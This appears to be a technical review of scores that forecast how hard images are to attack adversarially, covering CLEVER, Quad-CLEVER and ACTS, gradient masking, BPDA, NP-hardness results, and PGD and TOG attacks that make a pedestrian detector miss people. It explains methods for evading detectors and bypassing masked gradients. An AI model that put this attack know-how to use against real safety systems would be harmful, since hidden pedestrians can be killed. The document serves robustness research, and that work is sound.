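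They tested the idea on a 121-layer DenseNet, an image classifier, with 100 ImageNet photographs. One transformation cut each colour channel from 8 bits to 3, and the other applied JPEG compression. The table gives the average ℓ2 scores, computed with BPDA wherever there was a transformation:

| Target class | No transformation | Bit-depth reduction | JPEG compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| runner-up | 0.142 | 0.102 | 0.115 |
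| random | 0.356 | 0.262 | 0.278 |
| least likely | 0.447 | 0.347 | 0.363 |

The scores fell by 19% to 28% rather than rising sharply. This answers the objection from the staircase example, and the same bypass would work for the first-order estimate and Quad-CLEVER.

However, a score computed this way no longer estimates a lower bound for the transformed model. Cutting a channel to 3 bits turns levels 32 to 63 into 32 and levels 0 to 31 into 0. An attacker who lowers a pixel from 32 to 31 therefore changes the network's input by 32 levels, but under BPDA's approximation the change is only one level. The true distance could be well below the score. Weng and colleagues report only one set of attack distances and none specifically for the transformed networks, so we can't rule this out from their experiment.

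Their other arguments are less convincing. They use logits, but this doesn't prevent saturation in units deeper in the network. They also say Goodfellow's concern belongs to the black-box setting, where an attacker estimates slopes by comparing outputs at nearby points, whereas CLEVER uses automatic differentiation. But automatic differentiation also gives a derivative of zero on a staircase function, while comparing points more than one step apart would recover the overall slope. They say CLEVER gives a reasonable score "unless backpropagation fails", which is the case Goodfellow was worried about.

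They argue more convincingly that CLEVER's random sampling can escape a small masked region around the image. Quad-CLEVER lacks this protection because it computes the gradient and curvature only at the clean image.

### Masking that nobody planned

The reply works only if someone knows which part of the model to bypass. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading 2018 machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. Some causes of masked gradients are easy to miss, such as numerical instability or gradients that fade in a very deep computation.

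Masking can also be a side effect of saving memory. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) describes gradients that vanish or become chaotic in heavily quantized networks, which round their internal values to a few levels. An attacker can get around this by developing the attack on a full-precision copy and transferring it to the quantized network. Someone forecasting attack difficulty could likewise compute the score on that copy.

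Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, propose six automatic checks. Two of them don't require running an attack, so they could accompany a difficulty score. One flags an input if the gradient there has zero norm or can't be computed. The other evaluates the loss at 100 random points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 of the input, and flags the input if those losses differ from the loss at the input by 10% or more on average. The zero-norm check would catch Goodfellow's staircase. But as Pintor and colleagues point out, a model that passes every check may still be vulnerable to a stronger attack.

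Neither check is designed for gradients that are stable but point the wrong way. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, tried to measure this kind of masking on CIFAR-10 networks. One of his best measures is the cosine similarity between the directions of a single-step FGSM attack and a ten-step PGD attack. A value near 1 means the first gradient already points to where PGD ends up.

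A network trained on FGSM examples with a limit of 16/255 had a similarity of 0.07. It classified 77% of test images correctly under FGSM with a limit of 8/255, compared with 71% of clean images, but none under PGD. A network trained on PGD examples with a limit of 8/255 had a similarity of 0.72 and classified 35% correctly under FGSM and 30% under PGD. The FGSM-trained network's loss gradient was about 36 times as large as the PGD-trained network's, because its loss rose sharply near the image and then fell again. On such a network, the first-order estimate may be too short instead of too long.

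The measure has two weaknesses as a safeguard. An undefended network scored 0.06, so a low value can mean either masking or ordinary fragility, and Gomes says each architecture needs its own reference value. The measure can also miss subtle masking. A network trained with the geometry-aware method of Zhang, Zhu and colleagues scored 0.68, similar to the networks Gomes considered unmasked, although Hitaj and colleagues had found masking in that method. In Gomes's tests, this network's accuracy was 58.5% under AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of attacks, and 66.5% under PGD.

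### Hard to attack but close to the boundary

If the gradient is zero, PGD doesn't move, so an infinite difficulty score correctly predicts that PGD will never succeed. But the same score greatly overestimates the distance to the boundary, which may be very small, and how much work an attacker using BPDA will need.

Shor, Fetaya and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers*, found a large gap of this kind in models not designed to resist attack. A weight-space classifier first fits a small neural network that maps an image's pixel coordinates to its pixel values, then classifies the network's parameters instead of the pixels. To use the exact gradient, an attacker must backpropagate through every step of the fitting, and the gradient shrinks along the way.

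The table shows accuracy on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), with an ℓ∞ limit of 4/256:

| Attack | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | 89.1% |
| PGD through the whole fitting process | 94.9% | 79.1% |
| AutoAttack | 96.8% | 80.8% |
| BPDA | 9.5% | 16.7% |

Each time BPDA succeeds, it finds an adversarial example within the limit, so most of these images are less than 4/256 from the boundary. Someone who measured difficulty with PGD would have classed nearly all the digits as unbreakable at that limit. In the first section's terms, the interaction between input and attack is very large here.

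AutoAttack includes an attack that uses no gradients, but it didn't expose the problem on MNIST at this limit either. Athalye and colleagues list black-box attacks doing better than white-box ones as a warning sign of masking. On MNIST, that sign appeared only at much larger limits. At 32/256, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 44%, compared with 80% for PGD.

Shor and colleagues also present attack time as a practical barrier. They report 150 seconds per image for 100 PGD iterations, compared with 1.5 seconds to classify an image, although a separate comparison in the paper lists 9.8 seconds for the same attack. A ratio of 100 is unremarkable for 100 iterations, since each iteration then takes about as long as one classification. The model is slow because it fits a network to every image. This slows attacks on all images alike, so it has little effect on which images are harder to attack.

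Athalye and colleagues note that BPDA often needs more iterations than an attack with exact gradients, because each step is slightly wrong. A score that predicts the distance correctly may still underestimate the number of steps BPDA needs.

### Why no fast score works on every network

A score that can be computed quickly almost certainly can't avoid all of these failures for ReLU networks in general. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, prove that deciding whether a ReLU classifier has an adversarial example within a given limit is NP-complete. A proposed example can be checked quickly by running the model on it. But a method that always decided quickly whether one exists could be used to quickly solve every other problem whose solutions can be checked quickly, so P would equal NP. "Quickly" here means in a time that grows no faster than some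 power of the problem's size.

The proof turns a known NP-complete problem, 3SAT, into an attack. A 3SAT problem asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, such as "A or B or not C". The construction for the ℓ∞ norm is as follows:

1. Give each variable one pixel, and read a value above 0.5 as true and any other value as false.
2. Set every pixel of the clean image to 0.5 and the limit to 0.5, so that the attacker can reach every possible image.
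3. Build a ReLU network that outputs class 1 if the pixels satisfy all the conditions and class 0 if they don't, except that the clean image always gets class 0.

An adversarial example then exists exactly when the 3SAT problem has a solution. To turn pixels into true and false values, the network uses functions of the form (ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − μ)) / μ, which rise from 0 to 1 over a tiny width μ. Goodfellow used the same kind of narrow ramp. Between the ramps the output is flat, so the slope at one image gives no information about where a solution might be.

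A fast score that always equalled the distance to the decision boundary would solve 3SAT, so it can't exist unless P = NP. The same is true of a fast score that only had to rank inputs correctly by distance. If we add a second input at a known distance to the reduction from 3SAT, knowing which of the two inputs is closer to the boundary would also solve 3SAT.

Approximation has similar limits. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a lower bound within a factor of about ln n of the true ℓ1 distance, where n is the number of neurons. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9. According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), it is also NP-hard to approximate the steepest slope of a three-layer ReLU network, however large an error factor one allows.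 Under a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) gives a related result for the steepest slope within a region, which is what CLEVER estimates.

### Seven attacks against the exact distance

Marro and Lombardi found that ordinary attacks on small trained networks come very close to the true distance. They took about 2,300 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and trained nine networks per dataset, with roughly 2,000 to 80,000 parameters each. For each image they ran seven attacks, one of which only added random noise, and kept the nearest adversarial example. They then computed the exact ℓ∞ distance with MIPVerify, a solver that can prove no nearer example exists. The whole process took about 45,000 hours of processor time.

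The pool of attacks overestimated the exact distance by an average of 2.04% to 4.65%, depending on the dataset and the attack settings. In a straight-line fit, the pool's distance accounted for an average of at least 99% of the variation in the exact distance (R² ≥ 0.99).

The individual attacks were much less accurate. These are the average results with the slower of two settings:

| Attack | MNIST excess | MNIST R² | CIFAR-10 excess | CIFAR-10 R² |
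|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 11% | 0.98 | 19% | 0.95 |
| DeepFool | 22% | 0.92 | 6% | 0.99 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 18% | 0.91 | 11% | 0.93 |
| Brendel-Bethge | 19% | 0.81 | 509% | 0.17 |
| FGSM | 44% | 0.76 | 32% | 0.85 |
| Random noise | 414% | 0.62 | 1,207% | 0.91 |
| Nearest of all seven | 4% | 0.99 | 2% | 1.00 |

On CIFAR-10, random noise had to be about 13 times as large as the smallest successful change, but the amount of noise needed still closely tracked the exact distance.

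These results don't contradict the proof. NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and Marro and Lombardi built their hard networks from logical formulas without asking whether training would produce similar ones. NP-completeness also concerns how the difficulty grows with size, so no experiment on small networks could refute it. The attacks only had to find a close example, while the solver also had to prove that nothing closer existed.

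Marro and Lombardi left out the images for which the solver found no proof. These made up on average 12% of the images for MNIST and 16% for CIFAR-10, but 44% for one CIFAR-10 network. If attacks also do worse on those images, the true errors are larger. None of the networks used a defence known to mask gradients, and the best CIFAR-10 network classified only 56% of clean images correctly. The results are therefore weak evidence about large detectors or models like the weight-space classifiers.

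They also concern full attacks, not scores computed from a single gradient. DeepFool comes closest to such a score, because the length of its first step is the first-order estimate. But DeepFool's encouraging R² of 0.99 on CIFAR-10 is for the distance after the last step, not the first.

Agreement on distance also doesn't imply agreement on how much computation an attack needs. PGD got 5,000 iterations in the slower setting and 200 in the faster one, and most of the other iterative attacks also got far fewer in the faster setting. The pool's average error barely changed, from 4.09% to 4.65% on MNIST and from 2.21% to 2.04% on CIFAR-10. Each attack kept the nearest example it found, and Marro and Lombardi do not report when each attack first succeeded.

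Suppose two images are both 0.03 from the boundary, and PGD moves each pixel by 0.001 per step. On the first image, the signs of the gradient never change, so PGD crosses the boundary after 30 steps. On the second, the signs keep flipping, and PGD needs 90. DeepFool might take three iterations on both. If both attacks then refine the adversarial examples they found, they can both return a distance of 0.03 for each image. Even a score equal to the exact distance would rank the images as equally difficult, although the second took PGD three times as many steps.

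## The direct test: two attacks on a pedestrian detector

Most of the experiments described so far measured distances, but in September 2026 Xu and colleagues compared their score, Quad-CLEVER, with the number of steps two attacks needed. They reasoned that if difficulty is partly a property of the image, they should be able to estimate it from the clean image, and roughly the same images should be hard for different attacks.

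### The set-up

The target was YOLOv8s, the small version of a widely used object detector. Xu and colleagues took a model trained on everyday photographs and fine-tuned one copy on each of two datasets. BDD100K contains driving scenes in varied weather and light. EventPed has about 9,000 outdoor photographs, including night scenes and partly hidden pedestrians, each paired with a recording from an event camera, which registers changes in brightness. They kept only images with at least one person.

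For each image, they took the lowest Quad-CLEVER score among the detected pedestrians, then ran PGD and TOG, an attack designed for detectors. Both attacks had full access to the detector, an ℓ2 limit of 2.0, a step size of 0.005 and at most 500 iterations. They measured how hard each image was to attack by the number of iterations the attack needed to succeed.

An ℓ2 limit of 2.0 is tight for a detector. A change of that size, spread evenly over a 640 by 640 pixel colour image, a common input size for YOLOv8, would alter each value by less than half a brightness level out of 255. Saving the image in an ordinary format would erase the change. An attack probably concentrates its changes on the pixels around a pedestrian, where they can be larger.

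Xu and colleagues define cost as the effort needed to remove all the pedestrians from the detector's output, but they measure the effort needed to remove one. Suppose an image has two pedestrians, one at a distance of 0.05 from the boundary and the other at 0.60. With steps of length 0.005, removing the first takes about 10 steps, but removing both takes at least 120. The lowest score is therefore the right forecast of the effort they measured, but the highest score would be a better forecast of the cost they defined.

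Removing one pedestrian is a reasonable goal to study, since a car that misses one person can kill them. But the easiest pedestrian to remove may be a distant figure that the detector had barely found.

### How a detector filters its boxes

For an image of 640 by 640 pixels, YOLOv8 proposes 8,400 candidate boxes, one for each cell of three grids, as MMYOLO's *Algorithm principles and implementation with YOLOv8* explains. Each candidate has a position, a size and a confidence for every class of object. Two filters then shorten the list:

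1. The confidence filter drops every candidate below a threshold. Ultralytics' *Understand Object Detection*, a lesson from YOLOv8's developer, gives a default of 0.25 for a newer version of the detector. Xu and colleagues do not state their threshold.
2. Non-maximum suppression removes duplicates. In the simplest version, which *Phantom Sponges* (2022) describes, it keeps the most confident candidate of a class and drops all others of that class that overlap it by more than a set amount. It then repeats this with the candidates that remain.

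The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If two boxes are 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and one is 10 pixels to the right of the other, their IoU is 3,000/5,000 = 0.6. Xu and colleagues count a pedestrian as removed when no remaining person box matches the pedestrian's true box at an IoU threshold of 0.5. An attack can therefore also succeed by shifting a box, but Quad-CLEVER doesn't measure this because its margin depends only on confidence.

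A detector can still report a pedestrian after an attack has removed their original box. Suppose two heavily overlapping candidates for the same person have confidences of 0.80 and 0.75. Non-maximum suppression keeps the first and drops the second. If the attack pushes the first below the threshold, non-maximum suppression no longer drops the second, and the detector reports the person with a slightly different box. Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, say this is why detectors are hard to fool. Hundreds or thousands of candidates may overlap one person, and the attacker has to push them all below the threshold.

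One obvious strategy is to attack whichever candidate currently has the highest confidence. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2021) point out in *You Cannot Easily Catch Me* that this candidate can keep changing, which slows the attack.

Quad-CLEVER uses only one candidate for each pedestrian. Suppose that candidate has a margin of 1 and a second candidate has a margin of 0.9. Both margins are linear with a slope of 1, but their gradients are 60 degrees apart, so moving down one gradient lowers the other margin only half as fast. An attack that always lowers the larger margin travels about 1.27 before both reach zero, compared with Quad-CLEVER's forecast of 1. If the two gradients pointed the same way, the forecast would be exact. Such alignment seems plausible for many overlapping boxes, since they cover mostly the same pixels.

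### How well the score predicted the step counts

The rank correlation between Quad-CLEVER and PGD's step count was 0.975 on BDD100K and 0.922 on EventPed. For TOG, the correlations were 0.607 and 0.701. PGD typically succeeded within a few iterations on images with low scores, and on many of them after just one. The median number of iterations rose almost steadily with the score, to more than 100 for the hardest images.

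One way to interpret these numbers is to pick two images at random and use the score to guess which one takes more steps. A coin toss would be right 50% of the time. If the logarithms of the score and the step count follow a joint normal distribution, the guess based on the score is right about 93% of the time for PGD on BDD100K and 88% on EventPed. For TOG, it is right about 71% of the time on BDD100K and 75% on EventPed.

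The paper also gives the correlations by the number of people in the image:

| Dataset | Attack | All images | One person | Two people | Three people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K | PGD | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| BDD100K | TOG | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| EventPed | PGD | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| EventPed | TOG | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

An image with more people gives the attacker more chances to remove one, so a score could do well just by reflecting their number. The correlations within each group show that Quad-CLEVER captures more than the number of people. For TOG, the correlation falls as the number of people rises on BDD100K but increases slightly on EventPed. Xu and colleagues suggest that interactions among several people affect how hard TOG's attack is, which would explain the fall on BDD100K but not the increase on EventPed.

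For all EventPed images, the table gives 0.929 for PGD and 0.735 for TOG, while the paper's text gives 0.922 and 0.701. The BDD100K figures agree. The EventPed figures may differ because the text and the table treat images still unbroken after 500 iterations differently. EventPed is the harder dataset to attack, so it probably has more of these images.

Sampling error is unlikely to matter much here. Xu and colleagues do not state how many images they tested, but the number can be estimated from other EventPed results, which measure how far the rankings agree about the hardest images. To the precision given, the percentages for the hardest tenth are all multiples of 1/240 and those for the hardest fifth are all multiples of 1/480, so the EventPed test probably used about 2,400 images. With that many, the standard error of a correlation around 0.7 is about 0.01.

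### One distance measured twice

If the attack rescales each gradient to length 1, PGD's step count is the length of its path in units of 0.005. Quad-CLEVER estimates nearly the same length from the clean image, which would explain the correlation of 0.975.

The paper doesn't mention rescaling, but it is common for ℓ2 attacks. With rescaling, the step size is approximately an ℓ2 length, according to *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (2025). However, *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) describes a version of PGD that moves every pixel by the same amount even under an ℓ2 limit.

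Steps of that kind would fit the results poorly. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing all 1.2 million values of a 640-by-640 colour image by 0.005 gives an ℓ2 length of about 5.5. The first step would exceed the limit of 2.0, and any later steps would mostly rearrange the perturbation at the edge of the allowed region. A distance computed at the clean image would be unlikely to have a correlation of 0.975 with the number of such steps.

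Rescaled gradients are the most likely explanation. Raw gradient steps are also possible, but their length depends on the slope, so the count would follow the distance closely only if steep and shallow images happened to keep the same order.

Still, the result means that the slope and curvature at a single point usually predict how a large detector's confidence will change over the next hundred steps well enough to rank images. It also suggests that reappearing boxes don't disturb PGD's ranking much. But it doesn't show that Quad-CLEVER captures a difficulty that exists independently of the attack, because PGD follows the same gradient used to compute the score.

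### Why TOG is the stronger test

Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020) designed Targeted Objectness Gradient (TOG) for detectors that give every candidate box an objectness score, the probability that the box contains any object. The version Xu and colleagues used makes the detector miss objects. It computes the detector's training loss as if the image were labeled empty, then changes the pixels to reduce that loss.

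In *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020), Chow and colleagues describe this attack's goal as making the detector find no objects of any kind. They tested it on YOLOv3, an earlier detector in the same series. With an ℓ∞ limit of 0.031 and only 10 iterations, the attack reduced mean average precision, the standard measure of a detector's accuracy, from 83.4% to 0.3% on one dataset.

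With an empty target, the loss has no terms for box position or class. It is the sum of −log(1 − s) over all the candidates, where s is a candidate's objectness. The derivative of each term with respect to the candidate's logit is s, so a candidate with an objectness of 0.9 gets three times the weight of one with 0.3. TOG therefore gives the most weight to the objects the detector is most sure about, although the attack in this experiment succeeds as soon as the easiest pedestrian disappears.

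A constructed example shows how much this can matter. Suppose an image has two pedestrians, each with one candidate box, and the boxes have confidences of 0.9 and 0.3. The threshold is 0.25. The logits are linear in the input with a slope of 1, and their gradients are at right angles. An attack aimed at the weaker pedestrian needs 51 steps of length 0.005. TOG's steps mostly lower the confidence of the stronger pedestrian, so it needs about 165 steps to remove the weaker one. If TOG also tries to remove cars, as the original does, every confident car in the scene slows it further.

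Xu and colleagues attribute TOG's weaker correlation to interactions among candidate boxes, confidence filtering and reappearing boxes. But PGD has to get past the same two filters, so the filters alone can't explain why the score predicts PGD better. The difference between the two attacks' losses is a more likely cause. Competition between pedestrians doesn't fully explain the gap either, since the correlation on BDD100K images with a single person is only 0.74 for TOG, compared with 0.98 for PGD.

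The details of Xu and colleagues' TOG are unclear. According to MMYOLO, YOLOv8 has neither an objectness score nor an objectness loss, so they must have replaced them with something else. The person-class confidence would be a natural choice, and Wu and colleagues used it this way for their one-stage detectors. If Xu and colleagues did the same, both attacks would work on the same outputs and differ mainly in how they weight them.

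The original TOG also moves every pixel by the same amount. Keeping this rule would make TOG's first step overshoot the ℓ2 limit, which would weaken the correlation for a reason unrelated to objectness.

### Whether the attacks agree on the hardest images

The second prediction was that different attacks would struggle with the same images. Xu and colleagues tested it by ranking the images by score, by PGD steps and by TOG steps, and comparing the hardest 20% in each ranking. Two unrelated rankings would share about 20% of these images by chance. On EventPed, the overlaps were much larger:

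| Pair of rankings | Shared images among the hardest 20% |
|---|---|
| PGD and TOG | 80.2% |
| Quad-CLEVER and PGD | 73.1% |
| Quad-CLEVER and TOG | 64.8% |

Of the tenth of images that were hardest to attack with PGD, 95% were also in the hardest fifth for TOG. Of the tenth ranked hardest by the score, 83% were in PGD's hardest fifth and 75% were in TOG's.

The two attacks agree with each other more than the score agrees with either, so they share some difficulty that the score doesn't capture. Of every 100 images in PGD's hardest fifth, about 80 are also in TOG's. At most 65 of those 80 can also be in the score's hardest fifth, because that fifth and TOG's have only 65 of every 100 images in common. So at least 15 of the 100, and by similar counting at most 27, are hard for both attacks but not among the hardest by score.

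Reappearing boxes may account for some of the difficulty that the score misses. Both attacks must suppress every box on a pedestrian, but the score covers only one box. One could check this by computing the score for all the overlapping candidate boxes and using the largest value for each pedestrian. If that raised the overlap with both attacks, the extra boxes would explain part of the gap.

The 500-step cutoff may also have inflated the agreement between the attacks. All images that an attack never breaks tie for last place. If more than a fifth of the images are tied, which of them count as the hardest 20% depends on something arbitrary, such as file order. If the images were in the same order for both attacks, the two hardest groups would then share many images. Xu and colleagues do not say how many images stayed unbroken or how they handled ties, so we can't tell whether this happened.

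On BDD100K, the pattern was different. The score shared 85% of its hardest images with PGD, while PGD and TOG shared 71%. The paper does not give the rank correlation between the two attacks' step counts, but the other correlations restrict it. If ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the score's correlations with PGD and TOG on the same images, the correlation between PGD and TOG must lie between

ρ₁ρ₂ − √((1 − ρ₁²)(1 − ρ₂²)) and ρ₁ρ₂ + √((1 − ρ₁²)(1 − ρ₂²)).

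For BDD100K, this gives a range of 0.42 to 0.77. Even the PGD results for every image could therefore predict the order of TOG's step counts with a correlation of at most 0.77. Much of the gap between the score's two results on BDD100K comes from disagreement between the attacks, and no score that gives each image a single number could match both closely. For EventPed, the upper end of the range is above 0.9, so the attacks may agree much better there.

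The overlaps show that some images are hard for both attacks. Xu and colleagues call the attacks "substantially different" and conclude that Quad-CLEVER captures an "attack-agnostic property of image difficulty". However, both attacks follow gradients of the same detector, with the same norm, limit and step size. The input effect described in the first section is substantial within this small family of attacks, but it is an open question whether it would be as large in a more varied one.

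### Comparisons still missing

The most useful missing comparison is with the detector's confidence, which every detector already outputs. A pedestrian detected with confidence just above the threshold is usually easy to remove, which may explain why PGD broke many images in one step. If the lowest confidence among an image's pedestrians predicted the step counts almost as well as Quad-CLEVER, the gradient and curvature would add little.

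Comparing the results with the first-order estimate, computed once from the logit and once from the log-confidence, would show whether the network's own curvature helps. Xu and colleagues could compute all of these alternatives from the same images and compare them with their existing step counts.

The study also covers only one detector. The two fine-tuned copies share an architecture and a starting point, so agreement between them is weak evidence about other designs. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes two broad alternatives. Two-stage detectors first propose regions that may contain objects and then classify them, and earlier work found them harder to attack than one-stage detectors such as YOLO. Some transformer-based detectors predict their final boxes directly, without non-maximum suppression. A suppressed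 pedestrian can't reappear in these detectors in the way described above, so testing one would help show how much reappearance affects the forecast.

Neither copy had adversarial training, and the high correlation may not carry over to a detector that does, or to one with masked gradients.

Both attacks also use the detector's own gradients. Xu and colleagues did not test transfer attacks or query-based attacks. A query-based attack would use many of its queries to find the direction that Quad-CLEVER assumes is already known.

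Patch attacks would be a more demanding test. In a patch attack, the attacker changes a small area by as much as they like, for example by printing a pattern on a shirt. Knowing how far a clean image is from the boundary when every pixel can change slightly may not help much in predicting what an attacker can do with large changes to a few pixels. The slope and curvature at the clean image may also be poor predictors of how the model behaves so far from that image.

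Some patches are trained once and reused, so they have no step count for each image. Wu and colleagues trained a single pattern on 10,000 images and then placed it on people in new ones. Their pattern for YOLOv2 reduced the detector's average precision for people from 63.6% to 10.7%. Attacking another image with the same pattern takes no further optimisation, so a forecast could only predict whether the pattern works on that image. A patch optimised separately for each image would have a step count, and would allow a direct comparison with PGD and TOG.

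## Tests on image classifiers

Several groups have tested similar scores on image classifiers, using more attacks and networks than the pedestrian study. Nearly all measured whether an attack succeeds on an image within a fixed limit, rather than how many steps or queries it needs.

### Measuring the slope in the attack's direction

The first-order estimate assumes that the attacker moves straight down the margin's gradient, but many attacks move in other directions. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometrical Approach to Evaluate the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, therefore measured how fast the margin falls in the direction the attack takes. They call their score the Adversarial Converging Time Score (ACTS).

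Write y_j for the classifier's loss for class j, and t for the class with the lowest loss, which is the one the classifier picks. Let s_j be the rate at which y_j changes for each unit of perturbation. The score is

ACTS = min over j ≠ t of (y_j − y_t) / (s_t − s_j).

The numerator is the gap in loss between a rival class and the predicted one, and the denominator is the speed at which the attack closes that gap. Suppose the predicted class has a loss of 1 and two rivals have losses of 3 and 4. Each unit of perturbation raises the predicted class's loss by 2, lowers the first rival's by 2 and lowers the second's by 8. The gaps of 2 and 3 therefore close at speeds of 4 and 10, which takes 0.5 and 0.3 units of perturbation. The score is the smaller value, 0.3. If the attack closes none of the gaps, the image gets a fixed maximum score.

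Despite its name, ACTS measures a distance, because its speeds are per unit of perturbation, not per step. If the attack moves straight down the margin's gradient, ACTS equals the first-order estimate. For FGSM on a two-class model, it equals the ℓ∞ version of that estimate, up to a factor that depends only on image size.

ACTS can score the same image differently for different attacks, so it could capture some of the interaction between input and attack that a single score per image cannot. For example, its scores might reflect TOG's slow progress on images with several pedestrians.

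For FGSM, the direction comes from the gradient at the clean image, so ACTS makes its prediction before the attack is run. For attacks with several steps, Wang and colleagues average the speed over the directions of all the steps. The user has to run the attack to get those directions, and could then check directly whether the label has changed. The score also takes more computation than a short attack, because it needs the gradients of eleven class outputs (the predicted class and ten rivals), while a three-step attack needs only three gradients.

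### ACTS and CLEVER on ImageNet

Wang and colleagues tested ACTS on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with three networks: Inception-v3, ResNet-50 and VGG16. They attacked each network with FGSM, PGD and the basic iterative method (BIM), which is essentially PGD without the random start. For each network, they kept the images it classified correctly and compared the ACTS scores of those on which an attack succeeded with the scores of those on which it failed.

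Their measure is the overlap between the two groups' histograms as a share of the total area. This is roughly the share of images that someone would get wrong by guessing the more common outcome at each score. On the full set, the overlap was below 10% in 26 of 27 combinations of network, attack and limit. The table gives the ranges for a comparison with CLEVER on 1,000 of the images:

| Attack | ACTS | CLEVER, ℓ2 | CLEVER, ℓ∞ |
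|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1.3–9.8% | 10.4–19.1% | 9.0–17.7% |
| BIM | 1.4–10.9% | 10.7–16.4% | 9.1–15.2% |
| PGD | 0.9–6.1% | 7.5–15.8% | 7.7–12.9% |

These percentages depend on how many images the attack breaks. At the smallest limit, FGSM broke about 21% of the images that Inception-v3 had classified correctly, so guessing without any score that every image would survive would be wrong about 21% of the time. CLEVER improved on that guess only modestly, with an error rate of 14%, while ACTS was wrong 1.6% of the time.

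ACTS was also much faster than CLEVER. On Inception-v3 it took 0.05 seconds per image for FGSM and 0.13 seconds for the multi-step attacks, while CLEVER took 331 seconds. Checking 50 rival classes instead of 10 changed the overlap by less than 0.3 percentage points, so for nearly every image the nearest boundary seems to belong to one of the 10 most likely rivals.

The perturbations were tiny, however, with ℓ∞ limits of 0.1/255, 0.2/255 and 0.3/255. Even the largest is less than a third of one brightness level, and the common limit of 8/255 is about 27 times larger than that. A network is close to linear over such small distances, which suits a score based on the slope at the clean image. CLEVER is at a disadvantage because it looks for the steepest slope in a whole ball around the image. The overlap for ACTS grew with the limit in every combination, as expected if the linear approximation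 was getting worse.

Wang and colleagues compared ACTS only with CLEVER, and a plain first-order estimate might have done just as well. They also gave BIM and PGD just three steps, each half as long as the limit. The test therefore shows that ACTS predicts success within a very small limit, but it does not show whether ACTS would predict the number of steps in a long attack.

BIM's results also look odd. On all three networks, accuracy under BIM at a limit of 0.2/255 matches accuracy under FGSM at 0.3/255 to the second decimal. BIM would produce this match if it took its three steps of half the limit in FGSM's direction, without recomputing the gradient or keeping the total change within the limit, because the steps would then add up to 0.3/255. The match could also be a copying error, since CLEVER's overlaps differ between the two cases. Either way, the BIM results add little evidence that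 ACTS works across different attacks.

### Ranking images and ranking networks

Wang and colleagues also averaged each score over the images to compare the networks. ACTS and CLEVER put them in the same order, which they took as support for ACTS. But their own attacks put the networks in a different order. The table shows the average scores and the accuracy at the largest limit:

| Network | Average CLEVER | Average ACTS | Clean accuracy | FGSM | BIM | PGD |
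|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.370 | 4.459 | 71.6% | 27.7% | 18.5% | 22.3% |
| Inception-v3 | 0.215 | 3.047 | 77.2% | 43.1% | 36.7% | 36.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.126 | 2.558 | 76.1% | 34.8% | 25.5% | 26.6% |

Both scores rank VGG16 as the most robust network, yet it had the lowest accuracy under every attack at every limit. Its lower clean accuracy doesn't explain this, since under FGSM at the largest limit it kept 39% of its correct answers, compared with 46% for ResNet-50 and 56% for Inception-v3.

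One possible cause is that a few very robust images can raise an average without affecting how many images break. Suppose three images lie at distances of 1, 1 and 10 from one network's boundary, and all three lie at a distance of 3 from another's. The first network has the higher average distance, 4 against 3, but an attack that can move an image by at most 2 breaks two images on the first network and none on the second. The fixed maximum score could distort an average in the same way.

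So a score can rank images well within one network and still rank networks wrongly. A higher average Quad-CLEVER score is not a good reason to choose one detector over another, even if the score predicts step counts accurately on both. The share of images below a given score would be a better comparison, because it corresponds to the share an attack would succeed on.

### Predicting success on a model the attacker can't inspect

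An attacker who can't inspect a model can't compute its gradients. *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples* (Raina and Gales, 2023) trained a predictor on other networks and applied it to an unseen one. *Ranking the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Levy, Amit and colleagues, 2022) proposed "expected transferability", which estimates how likely a finished adversarial example is to fool an unknown model. *Quantifying and Exploiting Adversarial Vulnerability* (Karunanayake, Silva and colleagues, 2025) used the percentage of near-zero entries in the gradient. *OTI* (Liang, Liu and Pun, 2026) measured the texture of the main object in the image, without using a classifier.

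| Score | Computed from | Predicts | Attacks tested | Gain over random selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained predictor (Raina and Gales) | clean image, three known networks | whether the smallest successful change is below or above a threshold | FGSM, PGD | not reported for the predictions |
| Expected transferability (Levy and colleagues) | finished adversarial example, three further networks | success on an unseen network | FGSM, PGD, PGD with momentum | success rises from 33% to 95% for the top tenth (ImageNet, PGD) |
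| Zero gradient percentage (Karunanayake and colleagues) | clean image, gradient of the loss | susceptibility to attack | black-box attacks, with and without a substitute model | 34.5% more susceptible |
| Object texture intensity (Liang and colleagues) | clean image, outline of the main object | success on an unseen network | 14 transfer attacks, two query-based attacks | 7 to 14 percentage points for the top tenth |

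The gains aren't directly comparable, since the groups used different images, limits and definitions of success.

Expected transferability has by far the largest gain, but it requires creating an adversarial example rather than forecasting from the clean image. The attacker creates the example on one substitute model, runs it through three others, and averages one minus the confidence each gives to the true label. If those confidences are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, the score is 0.7. Confidences give a finer ranking than a count of how many of the three models the example fools, which has only four possible values.

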